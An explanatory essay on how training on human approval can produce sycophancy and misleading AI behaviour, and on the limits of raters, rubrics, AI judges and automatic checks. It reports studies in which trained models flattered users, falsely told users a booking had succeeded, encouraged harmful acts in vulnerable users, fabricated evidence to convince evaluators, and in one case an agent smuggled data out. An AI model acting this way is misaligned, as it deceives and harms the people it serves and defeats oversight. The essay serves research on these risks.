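Suppose the tenant's "scuff" is really a deep gouge. An honest reply says that the landlord can probably deduct something, and a flattering one says that the tenant is plainly in the right. The primary reward scores the honest reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.4. Users' approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the totals are

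honest: 0.7 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.4 + 0.9w

The honest reply scores 0.3 − 0.4w higher than the flattering reply, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.75. The last column below uses the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.1 and two replies that start out equally likely.

| Weight on approval | Honest total | Flattering total | How often the trained model gives the honest reply |
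|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 1.075 | 1.075 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 27% |

The damage begins well before the flattering reply's total exceeds the honest reply's. At a weight of 0.5, the honest reply still has the higher total, but about a quarter of tenants now get the flattering one.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also do harm together. Adding approval at a weight of 0.5 leaves the honest reply ahead, and so does cutting the primary reward's weight to 0.6 with no approval reward. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.69 to the honest reply's 0.67. These numbers are invented, but they show how changes could each look fine when tested separately, as OpenAI says its changes did.

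*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training makes a model that chooses among many possible replies more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The paper divides the starting model's replies to a question into those that endorse the belief and those that don't, then averages exp(r/β) within each group, where r is a reply's reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Agreement increases exactly when this average is higher for the endorsing replies. Under weak optimisation, comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough, but under strong optimisation, a few endorsing replies with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even when corrections score better on average.

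Training mostly changes how often a model gives replies it already produces, so a model that rarely endorses the mistake will usually change little. Shapira and colleagues attribute the reward gap to raters who favour replies that affirm the user's view. In their experiments, which included bias they added deliberately, these gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration.

### Do people really prefer agreement?

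Paid raters slightly favour replies that match the user's beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 described each pair of replies in terms of 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these to predict the crowdworker's choice. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the crowdworker chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured more truthful replies.

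The same team wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, so a typical one would probably do worse. The raters had no personal stake in the misconceptions and no internet access, so their errors are better evidence that people can miss falsehoods than that they enjoy hearing them.

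The main evidence on people with a stake comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and the expanded version published in *Science* (2026). The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the poster on 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

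In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right than people who talked to the other version. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

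This shows that people can approve of a model's responses without benefiting from them, but the comparison may overstate the gap between approval and benefit in practice. The alternative was a model instructed to call the person's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few people would enjoy hearing even from a friend. Since the conflicts were the participants' own, nobody knew who had been at fault.

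*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to be objective but respectful, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. About 200 people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, though with roughly 50 people per version in each study, small differences could easily have gone undetected.

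A larger experiment found that extra flattery can lower approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Before deciding, some talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning, while the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely to do so. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

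Although the ordinary chatbot's advice was slanted, it still brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart. Extra sycophancy weakened the effect but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount the flattery they are used to and use the information that remains.

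These results are compatible if people mostly dislike being contradicted and don't want much more praise than current models give them. In that case, rewarding approval does most of its harm by discouraging models from correcting users. It could still make a model more flattering than people like in the long run, since A/B testers preferred HH but many other users complained about it within days.

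### What training on approval can teach

Sharma and colleagues also optimised against the Claude 2 preference model in two ways. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes more often. When the researchers instead picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. The preference model rewarded both agreement and truth, so the outcome depended on the method and the starting model.

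Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a harsher case, in which users reward bad behaviour outright. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Other language models played the users. In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, the tool failed, and the user could see only what the assistant reported. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

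In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to using drugs. At first every user approved of encouragement, and the chatbot learned to provide it. Then the team made only 2% of users approve and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users and continued to give everyone else sensible advice. The reward favored this behavior because tailoring answers to each group earned more approval than giving both the same answer.

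The experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people. The team designed the situations so that bad behaviour would be rewarded, and in the therapy setting they gave the model a description of each user's character. However, the effect appeared even when only a small minority of users rewarded harmful answers, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about them, whereas a user's chat history or memory file can reveal a good deal about that user.

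### How much of the problem starts with preferences?

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed up by testing three open model families (SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. The table averages the scores over the three families. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

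| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Affirms the user when giving personal advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest increases. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, from 81.8 to 93.5, in the final stage, which Yang and colleagues class as training on verifiable rewards. They conclude that developers' choice of training examples may be more to blame than human preferences.

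That conclusion is too strong for models trained on clicks. Models rather than people produced Olmo 3's preference pairs, so its scores can't show what a thumbs reward would have done. Even for Olmo 3, the answer depends on the test. The earlier study found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO in the same 7-billion-parameter family, whose scores rose by only two to four points on each of these three tests.

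*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this disagreement. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs its confidence. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, a lead of log(0.8/0.1), or 2.1. A user's claim that reduces the lead by 1.5 won't change this answer, but it would change an answer with a lead of 1. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore make it look less sycophantic, even if users influence it as much as before.

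Yao and colleagues separated the two quantities in 13 versions of models from five families and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims inside the question, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Giving way in conversation came later, with post-training. When the user only objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), base models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained version dropped them more often than its base. When the user named a different answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as uncertain ones.

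This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where base models give way most, but the two studies tested models differently. Yang and colleagues had another model write increasingly forceful arguments and used an AI judge to grade free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and multiple-choice questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark behind the first row, cites evidence that just phrasing the user's view as a question changes the score substantially. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, but no studies of whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

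It's also unclear whether newer models are more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that their average sycophancy was comparable to the ordinary chatbot's, with no upward trend. But a Russian news report, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes Stanford research in which the tendency to agree with users was one of three known weaknesses of language models that had grown, while nearly half of those tracked had faded.

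### The case for keeping user signals

Even after the rollback, OpenAI said the thumbs data was often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Developers can learn from a click about a broken link, a misread question or a rude reply that no test covered. Without these signals, they would also depend more on raters and AI judges, who have their own biases. The bias towards agreement that Sharma and colleagues measured, for example, came from paid crowdworkers.

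Users aren't always wrong to disapprove of an accurate model. The people who found Naveed and Fain's objective version less respectful may have been right about its manner. Its greater accuracy under pressure also brought them no measurable benefit, since the final emails were about equally good with every version. A developer could reasonably conclude from such ratings that the model should correct people more kindly.

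Users also helped to expose the problems with the April update. Within two days, their complaints and other early signals had outweighed the favorable A/B test results. Clicks had shown that people liked individual answers, while written complaints described what was wrong with the model as a whole. This suggests using the two kinds of feedback differently. When a user gives a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth, a reviewer can work out what happened in a few minutes, whereas feeding the rating straight into the reward makes the model less likely to tell the truth next time.

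### Which remedies work?

The most obvious remedy is a separate test for sycophancy, which OpenAI promised to add to its release process. Such a test might well have caught HH, whose flattery was plain to ordinary users, but it is much less likely to catch behaviour aimed at a few people. When Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the scores often hardly changed. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the difference disappeared. Mixing safety data into training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those the model trained on, which only the developer can do.

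Using a second model to filter out problematic conversations before each round of training helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting.

How low the limit on approval's weight must be depends on the question. In the example, the flattering reply wins when the weight is above 0.75, because the honest reply's lead on the primary reward (0.3) is three quarters of its deficit on approval (0.4). If the lead were only 0.05, the limit would have to be 0.125. Approval therefore decides the outcome at lower weights when the primary reward scores the replies almost equally. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" too often with a weight of just 0.1 on approval.

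Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a mistaken user, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting level. In the example with equal weights, a penalty of 0.1 on the flattering reply would do this. The model would then give each reply half the time, as it did before training, whereas the primary reward alone would have raised the honest reply to 95%. The penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy the model learned earlier, and a developer has to know when the user is mistaken to apply it.

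The opposite danger is a model that never gives way. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can damage a model's ability to change its mind for good reasons. If the tenant adds that the gouge appears in the landlord's own photographs from before the tenancy, a model that sticks to its first reply is wrong.

Asking users for ratings after they see the results addresses the cause more directly. Suppose that a month later the tenant has lost the dispute, and would now rate the flattering reply 0.3 and the honest one 0.6. The honest reply then scores higher however much weight approval gets, because both approval and the primary reward favor it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

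Later satisfaction is still a form of approval, though. HH did well on daily return, and the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wanted to come back to the model that had made them less willing to apologise. A measure of benefit would have to record what happened afterwards, which developers rarely learn. Williams and colleagues also found training on longer conversations unstable when they tried up to ten steps. They expect better methods would make manipulation more effective too, if the final feedback can still be gamed.

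The remaining safeguard is a person who can stop a launch. OpenAI said it would formally treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. Such a rule would have given the testers' unease more weight in April. But testers can get used to gradual change, and the March version had already been released and remained the default for weeks. Testers can also miss behaviour targeted at a small group of users. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, there is an 82% chance that ten testers who resemble typical users will include nobody from that 2%.

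A veto also has to withstand commercial pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

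## What happens when people cannot judge the answer?

A paid rater has no deposit at stake and should be harder to flatter than the tenant, but can still misjudge an answer. Suppose the tenant asks how long they have to challenge the deduction, and the model gives a deadline. A rater who doesn't know the law can tell whether the reply is clear and polite, but not whether the deadline is right.

Answers become harder to judge as tasks get longer or more specialized. A rater has to read a long report to check a summary of it, and only an expert can check a diagnosis or a proof. An AI agent may work for hours and leave a log of thousands of lines. One bad step near the start can spoil everything after it, yet the agent's final message may look the same as it would after a success.

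Preference training also changes which errors the rater has to catch. In this invented example, the reward is the share of raters who accept a reply. The last column uses the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.1.

| Reply about the deadline | Raters who accept it | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 30% | 82% |
| Wrong and sloppy | 30% | 60% | 1% |
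| Wrong but polished | 75% | 10% | 17% |

Training here reduces wrong replies from 70% to 18% of the total. Raters are as careful as before, but they now accept 72% of the wrong replies they see, up from 36%, because most of the remaining ones are polished. If the model has no way to find the right deadline, training can only make its replies more polished.

### More approval without more right answers

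Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained another model of the same size to write programs that solve hard algorithmic problems.

For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after preference training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

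The team tried two reward models for reading. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as those verdicts did with one another (0.63).

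Wen and colleagues checked answers against those that people without a time limit had agreed on, and checked each program with a full set of about 34 tests.

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
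| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first column, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. In programming, at least, they weren't being lazy, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

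The models had learned different tricks for the two tasks. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the made-up evidence was more convincing (one example was a set of economic statistics) and the arguments were consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its errors were easier to spot.

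Developers often spot-check outputs to catch reward hacking, but Wen and colleagues point out that developers can be fooled in the same way. An automatic detector that read the model's internal activity did little better than chance on the new programs, although it had been almost perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

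These results need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the reading experiment and found that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The training code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and the reward model hadn't received the story at all. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

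Because the stories in the original experiment had been cut, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Training could only improve the quality of the argument. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

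They repaired only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would accept the repaired model's remaining errors more readily. People might, as in the deadline example, even though there would be far fewer errors.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second write-up of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that truncation is common in training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates a person with no time to check a long text. The second argument has some merit, because 5,000 tokens take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read and the evaluators had three minutes. But it doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy, because a model that summarises a long report for a busy reader has normally been given the whole report.

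The programming result holds up better. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the sample was small, with only ten evaluators, nine of whom made more errors after the model's training (p = 0.049).

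Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and the simulated bookings described earlier are a clear case. The corrected evidence suggests that the danger depends on what else the model could do to earn the reward. If it can find the right answer and raters can often recognise it, it can earn the reward by being right. Wen and colleagues' own control is consistent with this. When they rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

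### Expert raters and more time

The obvious remedy is to hire people who know the subject and give them more time. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, show how much effort this takes when the work is hard to judge. They wanted reliable comparisons of proposals for AI safety research, so they recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

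Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues in the other pair 53% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% over all judgements but 68% for those in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Discussion therefore raised agreement only among the confident judgements, which were a minority of the data.

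For the final set, Baig and colleagues applied an even stricter filter, keeping only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on every 15 proposals. With four researchers for each of the 135 proposals, that comes to about 90 hours, or roughly one expert hour per usable comparison, whereas the contractors who compared robot clips in 2017 needed three to five seconds for each comparison.

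Discussion can correct misreadings, which caused some of the disagreement, but it is less likely to settle disagreements about whether a proposed technique would work. Experts who agreed could still be wrong, because nobody carried out the 135 projects to see which were worth doing. Expert judgement plays the same role here as human judgement in the classic method, but there is less of it and it is concentrated on the clearest cases. A reward model trained on those labels would have little information about the proposals that divided the experts.

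### Raters with an AI assistant

Another approach keeps ordinary raters but gives them help, as in OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early example. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to critique code, using human feedback on the critiques. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", although most of those tasks weren't about code.

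The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Pairing the two works well as long as the contractor can check each complaint. Confirming that line 40 fails on an empty list is usually easier than finding the fault unaided, but to check a complaint about a legal deadline, the contractor still has to look up the deadline.

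Raters who can't check an AI assistant's help may just follow it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the risk that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation will always defer to the assistant, which would remove the benefit of using a human rater. It also discusses combining separate labels from human and AI raters.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested both ideas on raters who judged individual sentences. They focused on cases where the AI rater's confidence was at most 0.62. In these cases, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI. Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unassisted raters on cases the AI got wrong. Showing raters two contrasting AI outputs, as in a debate, seemed to reduce this over-reliance on the AI.

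*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives examples of how assistance can mislead raters. In one, three unassisted raters picked the correct option, A. The assistance broke the comparison into smaller questions with suggested answers, including that option B was better overall, with 80% confidence. All three assisted raters picked B, and they took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the unassisted raters. The researchers chose these cases because the effect was large, and each involved only a few raters, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't show how common it is.

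When a critic model helps raters judge answers, part of the judgement moves to whoever trains the critic and decides what raters see. Errors that both the critic and the rater miss enter the training data as if both had approved them.

### Written principles in place of ratings

AI feedback goes further and lets a model make the comparison. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, the judge model receives a question, two replies and a written principle, for instance that the more honest reply is better. It answers A or B, and the developer reads off how probable it considered each letter. Suppose A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward model trains on them with the loss

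−0.8 log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − 0.2 log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

This loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The reward model therefore learns how sure the judge was, whereas a single rater's click would count as complete certainty.

No person has compared the two replies. People wrote the principle, chose the judge model and, if the developer is careful, audited a sample of its verdicts. This makes the standard easier to inspect and change than the habits of several hundred raters, but it doesn't add to the judge's knowledge. If the judge model has the wrong deadline, it will label the wrong reply as more honest every time, whereas human raters might have disagreed with each other.

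Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the constitution, adopted in January 2026, to produce data that can train later versions of the model, including example conversations, responses that fit its values and rankings of possible responses. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains Anthropic's reasons, in the hope that the model will apply them sensibly in new situations, but keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its preference data comes from these rankings, and it warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document.

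OpenAI has been less specific about its equivalent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, reorganises the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, around five values, such as faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods to teach models these values and will share results later. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. The update therefore sets out a target, and doesn't show that a model labels OpenAI's training data according to the five values.

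A written standard helps a judge most when two principles conflict, as honesty and kindness may when the tenant's case is weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the spec is solid overall but complains that in many of its new examples, several principles already support the same answer. Such examples give a reader or a model little guidance on the difficult cases.

### Rubrics, and how well AI judges apply them

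A rubric is narrower than a constitution. People list what a good answer to one question, or one kind of question, should contain and assign points to each item. A model then checks a reply against the list and adds up the score. A rubric for the tenant's question might give 3 points for explaining ordinary wear, 2 for noting that the rules depend on the country and 3 for giving the deadline, and deduct 4 for a false statement of law. A lawyer can write the rubric once, and the model can apply it to thousands of replies.

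The human judgement is now in the list, so errors can survive if the lawyer forgot to cover them. Points can also create bad incentives. Suppose the policy hasn't learned the deadline. If its answer leaves the deadline out, it gets none of the 3 points. If its answer includes a made-up one, it gets the 3 points and loses 4 only if the judge notices. If the judge notices with probability p, a made-up deadline scores 3 − 4p points on average, which is better than leaving it out unless the judge catches at least three quarters of them. The lawyer could fix this by awarding the points only for the correct date, but then somebody has to put the correct date into the rubric for every country.

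Judges don't always follow the rubric either. Baig and colleagues used their 92 pairs of proposals to measure how well AI models could predict the experts' preferences. They instructed both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the models had chosen on that basis. When the team hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

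The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including some among the strongest at general agent tasks. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little, and the gap between them and the experts is more informative.

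One reader who commented on *TASTE* thought the test was unfair to both the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5, which couldn't search the web. The benchmark may therefore underrate careful human and model judges. But people and models that label training data rarely get even ten minutes.

When a model judges answers for training, the kind of error it makes matters more than its overall score. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can largely cancel that error by asking in both orders and averaging the results, as Baig and colleagues did. Averaging doesn't remove the preference for proposals that answer the question closely, because that preference depends on the content. A policy trained on such a judge would learn to restate the question and answer every part of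 it, whether or not experts thought the research worth doing. A developer would find this out before training by checking the judge against expert labels, so testing an automatic judge still required the 90 hours of expert time.

### Checks that a program can run

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead of a person, as in the last stage of Olmo 3's training. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, and the check takes almost no effort to repeat.

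People still decide what an automatic check tests. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was an automatic check, with no rater or reward model, and it trained the model to pass two easy tests. The full set of about 34 tests was also automatic, but it was much harder for a wrong program to pass. Errors can still survive in cases the tests leave out. Adding tests reduces these errors but seldom shows whether the code is readable or safe to change later.

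A check can also accurately measure the wrong thing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a log from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an AI agent may secretly pursue a second task. Assisted raters had followed a model's verdict that the agent's behaviour was suspicious, and the official label counted this as a mistake. The researchers read the log and found that the agent had smuggled data out. The label apparently recorded whether the secret task had succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed counted as innocent, and training on that label would have rewarded the failed attempt.

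Many tasks have no such check. Baig and colleagues mention research that forecasts the risks of future AI systems, and attempts to detect deception, which depend on knowing what a model believes and intends. Ordinary questions often have some parts that can be checked this way and others that can't. A program could compare the tenant's deadline with a table of deadlines by country, if a lawyer keeps the table up to date. It could not look up whether the tenant should accept the landlord's offer of half the deposit, because that depends on how good the photographs are, how much the tenant needs the money this month and how they feel about a hearing.

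## Do ordinary data labelling and alignment training share one pipeline?

Developers organise ordinary data labelling and alignment training in much the same way, often through the same companies and sometimes with the same people, but the two jobs call for different kinds of judgement. A lawyer who keeps a table of legal deadlines up to date is doing ordinary data labelling, because each entry has a right answer that someone else could look up. A rater who chooses between two replies to the tenant is doing alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers and users want.

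### From raw items to data

A labelling pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw items into labelled data. A letting agency that wants a program to sort photographs of walls into "wear" and "damage" could follow the same seven steps as a chatbot developer who wants to know which of two replies serves a tenant better.

| Step | Sorting photographs | Comparing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Choose items | Photographs of many kinds of wall | Users' questions, with replies from a recent version of the model |
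| Write guidelines | How deep a mark must be to count as damage | How to weigh accuracy, tone and length |
| Qualify raters | A test scored against correct labels | A test scored against the researchers' own choices |
| Add test items with known answers | Photographs that an inspector has already judged | Pairs in which one reply has a planted fault |
| Repeat judgements | Several people label the same photograph | Several people compare the same pair |
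| Adjudicate | An expert decides which label is right | An expert decides the facts, but can't decide taste |
| Export | A photograph and its label | The question, both replies and the choice |

Ordinary labelling and alignment training differ more in timing than in steps. A labelled photograph is just as useful months later, but comparisons lose value as the model changes and stops writing the kind of reply that raters saw. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a labelling firm delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer uses the first batches to correct the guidelines and may throw much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the model improve. If its training software isn't ready by then, the comparisons keep arriving and become outdated.

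### Which checks work without a right answer?

Test items with known answers work in both tasks, but they measure less when raters compare replies. A developer can plant an obvious fault in one reply, such as an answer about car hire when a tenant asked about a deposit. Someone who clicks at random has only about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten such pairs right, so the test is good at catching inattention. But a rater can pass it and still have poor judgement on close pairs.

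Qualifying tests also measure something different in alignment training than in ordinary labelling. OpenAI asked candidates for the InstructGPT work to flag sensitive text, rank replies and write answers to delicate questions. It compared the flags and rankings with its researchers' own, and looked for about 75% agreement. If the task were labelling photographs, this score would measure accuracy, but with replies it partly measures how much a candidate thinks like the researchers. Even so, the selected raters agreed with one another slightly less often (73% of the time) than a second group hired without the test (77%).

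Asking several people to judge the same item improves accuracy if there is a right answer and they make mistakes independently. If each of three raters labels 80% of photographs correctly, the majority label will be right about 90% of the time. But if 60% of tenants prefer the shorter reply, asking more of them only makes it more certain which reply most tenants prefer, and the other 40% haven't made a mistake that an adjudicator could correct.

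Exporting comparisons takes more care. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a reply, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers usually keep only which reply won. The winner only has to be better than the alternative, so it may still give the wrong deadline. A team that later reuses winning replies as examples of correct answers would teach the model any errors they contain.

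The number of records can also overstate how many independent opinions were collected. One rater who ranks nine replies produces 36 pairs, but those pairs are far from independent. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one question together stopped the overfitting.

### What an agreement figure means

Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 comparisons, about the rate among InstructGPT's selected raters, and each chooses reply A half the time. If they chose at random, both would pick A in a quarter of cases and both would pick B in another quarter, so they would agree half the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

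kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

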